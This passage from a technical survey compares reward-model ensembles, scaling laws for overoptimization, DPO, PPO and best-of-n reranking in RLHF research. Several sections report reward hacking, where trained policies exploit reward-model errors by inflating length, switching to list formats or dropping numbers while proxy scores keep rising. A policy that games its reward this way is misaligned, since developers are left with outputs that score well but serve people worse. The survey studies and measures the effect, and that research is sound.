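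One study trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretrained models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuning each of them five times. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data from the same source, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 samples more than half the time, on both the dialogue task and the Reddit task. Reward models with similar test accuracy can therefore give different best-of-n baselines.

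Combining reward models can be difficult because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary, so each model can add its own constant to all of its scores for a prompt. These constants do not affect best-of-n with one reward model or with the mean of several. They can make a rule that takes the lowest score unreliable, because the scores of the model with the lowest constant may then determine every selection. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the scores of each pair toward zero.

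The best-of-n experiments used n up to 64 on the Reddit task and up to 32 on dialogue. With the largest reward models on the Reddit task, responses selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the supervised model, as judged by a still larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models with shared pretraining and 90% for an ensemble of five with separate pretraining. Models with the same pretraining share many errors, so combining them corrects fewer of those errors.

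PPO moved much farther from the starting model and led to outright reward hacking, where the larger reward model's scores fell as the PPO objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of separately pretrained ones. Scores from a language model prompted to act as a judge, which had not been trained on the preference data, showed more of this decline. The larger reward model had been trained on the same data as the reward models used in PPO and probably shared some of their mistakes.

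Some faults remained with every ensemble of reward models. About 8% of answers in the helpful dialogue data were in list format, but after PPO roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries trained for factuality became shorter and dropped numbers. All five reward models scored outputs with these features higher, so no way of combining their scores could reveal the problem.

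Eisenstein and colleagues looked for these faults only in models trained with PPO. Their best-of-n runs reached at most 3.2 nats, so they don't show whether best-of-n would avoid the faults if pushed as far as PPO. If the reward models all scored lists higher, best-of-n would favor lists too whenever only some of the samples were lists.

The two ensemble studies also measured PPO differently. Coste and colleagues followed the scores during each run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model to near convergence for each penalty and compared the end points. The second method takes more compute but avoids measuring a policy partway through a run, when it may not yet have reached the best score available at its current divergence.

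Later researchers looked for ways to limit overoptimization with less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that share most of their weights and methods that average several reward models' weights into one. Yang, Ding and colleagues (*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, 2024) improved a single reward model by continuing to train it on text generation while it learned preferences. They also tested it with best-of-n and PPO, against a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and reported less overoptimization with each.

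### Carrying the law over to direct preference training

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much optimization can still make its results worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the models diverged further from their starting point. With weak constraints, models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

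Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold reward with the GPT-4 win rate and fitted the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d). This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the general shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore support the claim that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show that DPO follows the reinforcement learning law in particular.

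The cause is probably different. PPO uses the reward model to score new answers during training, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the preference data, which leaves the probabilities of other answers poorly determined. In an example from the paper, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory judgments about the first two and none about the third. The DPO loss is equally low whether the model divides its probability between the first two or gives all of it to the third.

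### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of preference data size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and uses it to examine how far developers should optimize with the data they have.

In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

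$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with K matches the early rise in the older laws, where the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Best-of-n gives an intuition for the square root, because the best of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large, and the divergence is close to log n.

The part with M is new. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even if we learned from the data exactly how good each of those was, we could do no better than choose the best one. After that point, a larger KL budget doesn't help, and more data raises the limit on the gain only slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by 11%, from 4.45σ to 4.94σ.

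Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy can come within a constant factor of the limit. They recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), which doesn't determine a specific n. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, extra optimization could stop helping anywhere between about 6.1 nats, where their guaranteed gain levels off, and 12.2 nats, where the upper limit levels off. For best-of-n, that means an n between roughly 1,200 and 540,000.

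The researchers tested the formula with much newer and larger models than the 2022 study used. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n. They then checked how well different functions of M predicted those peak scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation each function explained, for the smallest proxy with best-of-n.

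| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth proportional to M or √M. It distinguishes √(log M) from log M much less clearly, because the two are almost linearly related over this range of M. With clean labels, the predicted √(log M) form fitted better than log M for all but the smallest of the three proxies, where the difference was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The abstract's R² range of 97% to 99% matches only the clean-label results, as R² was about 95% to 96% with noisy labels.

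The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the wider variety of prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

The new formula describes how high the peak can be but not the fall beyond it, so it doesn't replace the older laws. In the proofs, the proxy score equals the average true reward given the data, so optimizing it harder can't reduce the true reward on average. Real proxies have no such guarantee, so Gao and colleagues' β is still needed to describe how quickly answers get worse once optimization has gone too far.

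Aouad and colleagues did not retest the law for reinforcement learning either, since they trained no policy with PPO. They tested best-of-n and exponential tilting, which is the distribution that KL-regularized training would ideally produce. They approximated this distribution by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt. The peaks followed √(log M) about equally well under both methods. Aouad and colleagues list tests with trained policies and with human preferences as future work.

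## When have trained models matched or beaten best-of-n?

Unlike WebGPT, several later comparisons found that trained models matched or beat best-of-n. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) found PPO slightly ahead of best-of-n at following instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) reported that DPO matched or beat best-of-n at summarization and dialogue. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) also found PPO ahead, although with an ordinary reward model PPO needed a KL penalty to beat best-of-n. All three papers used policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer, while WebGPT's largest model had 175 billion.

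### How AlpacaFarm simulates human feedback

AlpacaFarm is a toolkit for running human-feedback experiments with language models in place of human labelers. Dubois and colleagues repeated the main experiments with people to check that the simulation ranked the methods in the same order.

The simulated labelers are 13 annotators, each a language model with its own prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts include an instruction to prefer long or short answers. Without added noise, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person.

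The program randomly reverses 25% of the annotators' choices when they label training data, because people are inconsistent. It doesn't add this noise when evaluating finished models. Random reversals would pull every win rate toward 50% without changing how the models rank.

The researchers divided 42,000 instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca into four parts:

- 10,000 with example answers, for supervised fine-tuning,
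- 10,000 on which annotators compared two answers,
- 20,000 without labels, for methods such as PPO that generate their own answers,
- 2,000 for development.

The starting model was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on the first part. The reward model learned only from comparisons between two of the starting model's answers.

The final test measured how often judges preferred each system's answer to Davinci003's on 805 instructions from five public test sets. The table's simulated column covers models trained on simulated comparisons and judged by simulated judges, while the human column covers models for which crowdworkers provided the comparisons and did the judging. Expert iteration means fine-tuning the starting model on best-of-n outputs.

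| Method | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 ± 1.8 | 55.1 ± 1.7 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 ± 1.7 | 50.7 ± 1.8 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 ± 1.7 | 45.7 ± 1.7 |
| SFT (starting model) | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 44.3 ± 1.7 |

DPO reached 46.8% in the simulation, the same as PPO, but the researchers did not test it with people.

### How large was PPO's lead?

PPO led best-of-n by 4.4 points with human feedback and by 1.8 points in the simulation. The printed errors match one standard error for 805 instructions, so 95% margins are about twice as wide. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 9.3 points for the human lead and −3.1 to 6.7 for the simulated lead, so neither rules out a tie. The human lead is 2.6 points larger, but that difference has a standard error of about 3.5, so it could easily be chance.

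The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because both methods were compared against the same Davinci003 answers and a weak answer helps both. Comparing the two methods on each instruction would remove that shared variation.

It is also unclear which n produced the human result. The main table labels it best-of-1024, the paper's default, but a later table lists a 51% human win rate for best-of-16, and an appendix puts the best n at around 16. The smaller number seems more likely, because the text beside the later table describes best-of-16 as the best human-feedback method apart from PPO. The n used affects whether the comparison was fair, because the researchers stopped PPO early after finding that it peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps. If best-of-n ran at n = 1,024, it was well past its own peak, and PPO had an advantage from tuning.

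Answer length may explain part of the lead. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Among the systems that learned from human feedback, the average was 458 for expert iteration on best-of-16 outputs, 565 for best-of-16 and 683 for PPO after 40 steps. Win rates rose in the same order. Length can't fully explain the win rates, though, because a model fine-tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples wrote longer answers (383 characters) than the starting model but won less often (40.7%).

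PPO can make answers longer than the starting model usually writes, whereas best-of-n can return a long answer only if one appears among its samples. This is an advantage for PPO if people value the extra detail. Dubois and colleagues were not sure that it was, since they still found invented facts in the longer answers and could not tell whether training had improved accuracy.

### Without label noise, best-of-n came out ahead

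Dubois and colleagues also increased the number of PPO steps and the number of samples for best-of-n and expert iteration, and plotted the win rate against the reward model's average score. They did this with three sources of preferences, using each source for both training and evaluation.

With both human preferences and the noisy simulated annotators, win rates rose and then fell as the reward increased. With a single GPT-4 prompt and no added noise, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have chosen the wrong method for human feedback, even though GPT-4's individual judgments matched people's about as well as the 13 annotators' did.

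A follow-up experiment with best-of-n tested which part of the simulation caused the decline. With 13 annotators and no random reversals, win rates kept rising with n. Adding reversals to the single GPT-4 prompt produced a decline, which was strongest with both the reversals and the 13 annotators.

Randomly reversing labels weakens the measured preference, which helps explain this. If annotators prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, reversing a quarter of their choices lowers the figure to 60%. That halves the distance from an even split, so measuring the preference equally well takes about four times as many comparisons. With only 10,000 comparisons, the reward model makes more errors, and a search over many samples finds answers that it scores too highly. Coste and colleagues likewise saw visible overoptimization in best-of-n only with wrong labels.

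However, the simulation resembles human data partly because the researchers chose a noise level that would cause overoptimization. They tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that did so. The experiment therefore shows that noisy labels can cause the decline, but it isn't independent evidence of how strong the decline will be with people.

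The labels also mattered more than the choice of optimizer. Human judges preferred the PPO model trained on noisy simulated labels to Davinci003 in 43% of comparisons, slightly below the starting model's win rate. PPO won 50% when trained on GPT-4's labels and 55% when trained on human labels. Best-of-16 with human labels won 51%, which is 4 points below PPO with human labels but 8 points above PPO with noisy simulated labels.

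### DPO and the best of 128

To train the policy directly on preference pairs, Rafailov and colleagues start from the exponentially tilted distribution that KL-regularized training aims at, and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The result is the usual reward-model loss with a ratio of probabilities in place of each score:

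$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)\big], \qquad \ell_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the changes in log-probability, relative to the starting model, of the preferred answer and the other one. The average is over the set of comparisons D.

Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. With β = 0.5, the value the researchers used for summarization, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.69. The policy then implies that people choose the preferred answer two times in three.

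The DPO paper compared DPO with PPO and best-of-n on summarizing Reddit posts, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. It also compared DPO with best-of-n on single-turn dialogue, using a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations. For summarization, best-of-n sampled from a supervised version of the language model GPT-J. No supervised model was available for dialogue, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the replies that people had preferred. In both tasks, a reward model trained on the preference data chose the best of the n samples.

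GPT-4 was the judge. It compared summaries with ones written by people, and dialogue replies with the preferred replies in the test data.

On summarization, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, which was PPO's best temperature. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-n, whose results appear only in a graph. On dialogue, DPO matched or beat the best of 128 samples when each method used its best temperature.

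Rafailov and colleagues tried n of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 on both tasks and reported that best-of-n leveled off at roughly 64 to 128 samples. Because 128 was the largest n, the evidence for a plateau is mainly the small gain from 64 to 128. That step was also small, adding only 0.69 nats of divergence, about half as much as the step from 16 to 64. The results justify stopping at 128 in this experiment, but we can't infer from them how well a thousand samples would have done.

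### Why include a method that is too expensive to use?

Rafailov and colleagues describe best-of-n as computationally impractical even for moderate n, because it requires generating n answers to every question. They included it because it tests the quality of the reward model separately from the quality of PPO training. If a PPO model does badly, the cause could be either the reward model or the training.

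Their dialogue experiment shows why a best-of-n baseline is useful. The researchers tried a public PPO model trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. Best-of-128 did succeed, which suggests that the preference data were good enough and that something had gone wrong elsewhere, although the public PPO model came from a separate pipeline. Without the best-of-128 result, the data might have seemed to contain little that a model could use.

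The DPO researchers had no working PPO model for dialogue, so they treated best-of-128 as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance." They argued that both methods optimize the same reward and pointed to their summarization results. WebGPT gives reason to doubt this substitution, because its best-of-64 and PPO models used the same reward model, yet their win rates against the starting model differed by ten points. The dialogue result therefore provides evidence about how DPO compares with reranking, but little evidence about how it compares with PPO.

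The ranking of the trained models also depended on the judge. The researchers asked people and GPT-4 to compare DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, with PPO's. They gave GPT-4 two prompts, one of which also asked for conciseness.

| Judge | DPO preferred to PPO (%) |
|---|---|
| People (272 judgments) | 58 |
| GPT-4, asked for a precise and concise summary | 54 |
| GPT-4, asked only about the important points | 47 |

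When the prompt didn't ask for conciseness, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, which was enough to put PPO ahead. The researchers used the conciseness prompt for their main results because its judgments matched people's better. They did not ask people to judge best-of-n, so the comparison between best-of-n and DPO relies on GPT-4 alone.

### A 2025 comparison with a shared reward model

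Xu and colleagues kept more of the setup fixed by using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for every policy and reward model, training them on the Reddit summarization data, and giving best-of-n and PPO the same starting model and the same reward model. They used Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger language model, to compare each summary with one written by a person.

Their main interest was a way to make reward models more cautious about unfamiliar answers. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning, continues to train an ordinary reward model by repeating three steps:

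1. Best-of-n selects answers using the current reward model.
2. The program measures how far the selected answers' scores exceed those of the reference model's answers.
3. An update reduces that lead, while keeping the reward model accurate on the human comparisons.

In symbols, the method looks for the reward model that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{best-of-}n})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

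where 𝓛 is the usual loss on the comparisons and λ sets its weight. A selected answer can keep a high score only if lowering it would make the reward model worse at predicting people's choices.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons with human summaries that each method won. The starting model won 25.6% and DPO won 38.8%. (The paper's caption for the best-of-n results says that they concern movie reviews, but the numbers match its summarization results.)

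| Method | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| Best-of-32 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| Best-of-64 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Best-of-128 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2 | 36.0 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 7.2 | 40.8 |

With the ordinary reward model, PPO with a penalty beat best-of-128 by 6 points. Without the penalty, PPO finished 193 nats from the starting model and won only 7.2% of comparisons, far less than the starting model did. A reader who saw only one of these PPO runs could conclude either that reinforcement learning clearly beats reranking or that it ruins the model.

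Best-of-n was still improving at n = 128, where the formula gives a distance of 3.9 nats from the reference model. PPO with the penalty was 9.2 nats away. Best-of-n would need about 27,000 samples per summary to get that far, though the distances are not strictly comparable, because Xu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 for best-of-n and 0.1 for the reference model. The gap between the methods may therefore be due more to stopping at 128 samples than to a flaw in how best-of-n uses the reward.

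With the pessimistic reward model, best-of-64 came within two points of the best PPO model and beat the version of PPO that used a penalty. Changing the reward model therefore removed most of PPO's lead, with the sampling unchanged.

Xu and colleagues report no margins of error. The best-of-n results with the pessimistic reward model go up and down by two or three points as n doubles, with no clear pattern, so differences of that size are probably noise. PPO's 6-point lead is larger, but it comes from one training run with one small model.

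The order was the same in a test on movie reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied both the training preferences and the final score. The starting model averaged 89.6, best-of-n 90.7, PPO with a penalty 91.8 and DPO 95.0.

DPO in these experiments learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Online DPO instead generates new answers during training and labels them with a reward model. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), three rounds of online DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, from 22.9% to 33.2%. A small ranking model chose the training pairs. The results table doesn't include a test of the original model with the same ranking model reranking its answers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required training.

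### How the judge can change the gap

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared one image from a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, with the best of 16 images from the original model. The training reward came from an automatic object detector instead of human preferences, and a vision-language model selected the best image, so the margins don't carry over to preference learning. But they vary with the judge, which makes the comparison an unusually clear test of how much the judge matters.

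In the main test, which counted an image as correct only if two automatic judges accepted it, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind the trained model. Human raters found smaller gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points in two separate checks. On the images in the first check, the gap was about twice as large when measured with a detector similar to the one used in training. There was no gap when the same images were scored with a vision-language judge similar to the model that had selected the images.

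Each automatic judge was biased toward the method whose scoring resembled its own. The detector missed more correct images from the original model than from the trained one, and the vision-language judge accepted more of the selecting model's mistakes. Bhatnagar recommends that people check the images best-of-n selects, since a judge that is accurate on random images may still share errors with the selecting model.

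The number of samples best-of-n needs also depends on what counts as matching a trained model. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that about a million samples would be needed to match what reinforcement learning added within 1,000 steps. The estimate comes from extending fitted lines far beyond the data, to the point where best-of-n from an early checkpoint would catch up with best-of-n from later ones, with n samples for each. Reranking baselines are usually compared with a single answer from the trained model, and matching that could take far fewer samples.

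### The conditions under which the order changed

The table sets the language-model comparisons beside WebGPT.

| Comparison | Task | n | Judge | Answers behind the reward model | PPO tuning | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers from web research | 64 | People | Mostly cloned and best-of-n | A couple of stopping points tested by people | Best-of-n |
| Dubois and colleagues, human feedback | Single-turn instructions | 16 or 1,024 | People | Starting model only | KL penalty tuned, stopped early | PPO, narrowly |
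| Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 feedback | Single-turn instructions | 1,024 | GPT-4 | Starting model only | Several stopping points compared | Best-of-n |
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | Reddit posts | Up to 128 | GPT-4 | From an earlier project | Best sampling temperature chosen | DPO |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | Single-turn replies | 128 | GPT-4 | From an unknown model | No working PPO model | DPO, or level |
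| Xu and colleagues, ordinary reward model | Reddit posts | 16 to 128 | Qwen | From an earlier project | With and without a KL penalty | PPO with penalty; best-of-n over PPO without it |

Neither the number of samples nor the use of human judges explains why best-of-n wins in some studies and loses in others. Best-of-n won with 64 samples in WebGPT but lost with 128 on Reddit summaries. Human judges preferred best-of-n in WebGPT but preferred PPO in AlpacaFarm.

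Better tuning is the best-supported explanation for why PPO sometimes beats best-of-n. Xu and colleagues moved PPO from far below best-of-n to clearly above it by changing only the KL penalty. AlpacaFarm's early stopping also supports this explanation, as does Gao and colleagues' finding that PPO reached a higher gold score than best-of-n when each was stopped at its peak. Small models make this tuning practical. A PPO run in AlpacaFarm reached its peak in less than two hours on one eight-GPU machine, less time than a single iteration took in WebGPT.

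The source of the reward data has a less simple effect than WebGPT suggested. Nakano and colleagues thought PPO did worse than best-of-n because the reward model was trained on few answers like PPO's. AlpacaFarm's reward model was trained on none, yet PPO still beat best-of-n. PPO's performance also peaked within the first fifth of its training, as one would expect if the reward model soon became unreliable. Stopping early may have let PPO achieve most of its gain before that happened.

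A reward model can also suit one optimizer better than the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, because it picks the best of the n samples. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, since it also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a reward model gives a bad answer 0.01 and a good one 0.03. Best-of-n picks the good answer whenever it appears. With β = 0.1, the ideal KL-regularized policy raises the ratio of the good answer's probability to the bad one's by only 22%. Lowering β would help on this prompt, but might allow too much drift on prompts where the gaps are larger.

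The effect of the task is harder to isolate. Trained models did best on short, single-turn tasks, which have no unpredictable search results for best-of-n to judge in hindsight. But reranking also won on GopherCite's short factual questions, where the model did no browsing of its own. WebGPT differs from the later experiments in task, model size and tuning, so it is unclear from these results how much each difference contributed to its 68% against 58%.

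## What does a best-of-n control isolate, and what does it miss?

A best-of-n control tests how well a reward model ranks the starting model's answers. Researchers use it to find out whether a disappointing result comes from the reward model or from the training that used it. The control misses anything that matters only during training, such as the size of the gaps between scores, and it doesn't show how the reward model scores answers that the starting model doesn't write.

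Best-of-n has no training run that can diverge. A PPO run can fail because of a badly chosen learning rate or KL penalty, even if the reward model is good. Best-of-n code can still contain bugs, but a researcher can find many of them by reading a few samples beside their scores.

A single number, n, sets the strength of selection. A researcher who has drawn 64 samples per prompt can reuse them to estimate results for every smaller n, while each new value of PPO's β needs a new training run. Sampling temperature also matters, but a researcher can fix it before comparing reward models.

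As Stiennon and colleagues pointed out, the scale of the reward model's scores doesn't affect best-of-n. With PPO, a researcher may have to choose a new β for each reward model.

The control is cleanest when every reward model scores the same samples. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, generated 16 answers per prompt with a supervised model and used each of four reward models to choose from them. Any difference in the results could therefore come only from the scores.

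### What each pattern of failure suggests

Suppose a researcher runs best-of-n and PPO with the same reward model, and people compare each method's answers with the starting model's. A method fails if people don't prefer its answers.

When best-of-n and PPO both fail, the cause may be the reward model or the starting model, since the methods share both. If the starting model's samples are nearly identical or all bad, choosing among them helps little even with a perfect reward model, and PPO has few good answers to reinforce. To check, the researcher can ask people to pick the best of the same n samples. If their picks clearly beat a random sample, the samples contain better answers and the reward model is failing to find them. The researcher can also try a smaller n, since a usable reward model can fail when n is too large.

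When best-of-n works but PPO fails, the reward model evidently ranks the starting model's answers well enough to be useful, which points to a problem in the training. Rafailov and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in dialogue, where the public PPO model failed and best-of-128 did well. However, the reward model could still be at fault. It may misjudge the unfamiliar answers that PPO reaches, as Nakano and colleagues suspected in WebGPT, or its scores may be too close together for PPO to learn quickly. The reward curve from the PPO run helps to distinguish these causes. If the reward rose but people didn't like the answers any better, the policy probably learned to exploit the reward model. If the reward hardly rose, the cause is more likely poor settings, a bug or scores that are too close together.

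When PPO succeeds but best-of-n fails, n may be too small, the improvement may require answers that the starting model rarely gives, or the reward model may be noisy. Suppose quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors are five times as large as the real differences in quality. The best of 16 samples then improves quality by only about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a perfect selector. PPO can in principle do better with the same scores because it averages over thousands of answers, so random errors partly cancel. Researchers should also check whether PPO won partly by writing longer answers, as it may have done in AlpacaFarm.

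### Using best-of-n in place of PPO

Some reward model researchers use only best-of-n. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) chose it because PPO can be unstable and slow to optimize, and because best-of-n separates the reward model's quality from the optimization process.

One method aims to make reward models score good and bad answers further apart. In each training batch, it computes the average lead in score of the preferred answer over the other one. If a pair's lead is below that average, the method subtracts the average from the lead before calculating the loss. For a pair with a lead of 0.5 in a batch with an average of 1, this raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97, so training pushes harder to widen the gap.

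Qin and colleagues tested four reward models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on samples from a small policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter one. They raised n from 2 to 256 and used GPT-4 and a larger reward model as judges. With the small policy, win rates rose and then leveled off or fell slightly, peaking at n = 64 for the smallest reward model and n = 8 for the largest. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so some of the small declines could be noise.

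Best-of-n can show whether a new training method improves a reward model's ranking of responses. One new loss, designed to widen the gaps between reward scores, raised the smallest model's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 58.9% to 65.2%, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's only from 71.7% to 72.0%. Best-of-n can't detect the wider gaps, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the loss had doubled every gap and left the order unchanged, all the best-of-n results would have been the same, while PPO at the same β might have behaved very differently.

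*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by their best-of-16 results with a fixed 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and separately by the results of PPO training. It says the best-of-16 ranking "directly reflects the reward models' ability". This is true of their ability to rank that policy's answers, but a reward model that is unusually good at telling excellent answers from good ones gets little credit if such a small policy seldom writes either.

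### A perfect ranking can make training slow

Suppose a starting model gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.98, 0.99 and 1. Both rank the answers correctly. The table shows the percentage of the time each method returns each answer. The ideal policy is the tilted distribution that KL-regularized training targets, with β = 0.1.

| Method | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
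|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3, either reward model | 3.7 | 25.9 | 70.4 |
| Ideal policy, scores 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Ideal policy, scores 0.98, 0.99 and 1 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 36.7 |

The two reward models would score equally well in a best-of-3 control. But the ideal policy for the first reward model almost always gives the best answer, while the ideal policy for the second barely differs from the starting model.

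The table shows where training would end if it worked perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* examines how long it takes to get there. The key quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores vary over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

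Policy-gradient methods such as PPO reinforce an answer more strongly the further its score is above the policy's average. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. Without the KL penalty, the gradient for a logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the best answer in the example, this is ⅓ × 0.5, or 0.167, with the first reward model and ⅓ × 0.01, or 0.0033, with the second. The second gradient is 50 times smaller, even though both reward models rank the answers in the same order.

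The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. The variances in the example are 0.167 and 0.000067, so the bound is about 14 times as high for the second reward model, though actual training times could differ by more or less than that. The proof also shows that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly during training, so a policy can't soon make up for a slow start.

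A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but the paper proves that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train the same policy much faster if it scores one excellent answer far above everything else. That second reward model would do very badly at best-of-n. If the starting policy gives the excellent answer once in 1,000 tries, best-of-16 would miss it 98% of the time and would then usually return one of the worst samples.

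The proof that compares the two reward models assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every answer. A real training run must sample the excellent answer before it can reinforce it, so the inaccurate reward model's advantage could be much smaller in practice.

### Testing the effect of reward variance

Experiments in the same paper tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong public reward model supplied the "ground truth" scores and labeled the training data for five new reward models. The five differed in the share of training prompts that came with pairs of the starting model's own answers, which ranged from all to none. The other prompts came with answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model kept the ground truth's ranking but compressed the differences between scores.

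The researchers put all the scores on a common scale, then trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses less compute than PPO. The table includes three of the five trained reward models, the compressed one, and the ground truth.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the starting model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
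| Half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Correct ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The policy trained with compressed scores improved much more slowly, as measured by the ground truth, than policies trained with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the inaccurate reward models worked better than training on the ground truth. A best-of-n control would miss this difference because best-of-n would return the same answers with the compressed scores as with the ground truth.

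After one epoch, the gain in ground truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificial one with compressed scores helped make the correlation with accuracy negative. The paper notes that accuracy isn't always negatively related to progress.

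Accuracy also matters more in longer runs. With inaccurate reward models, the ground truth reward leveled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models had typically moved less from the starting model when they reached the same ground truth reward.

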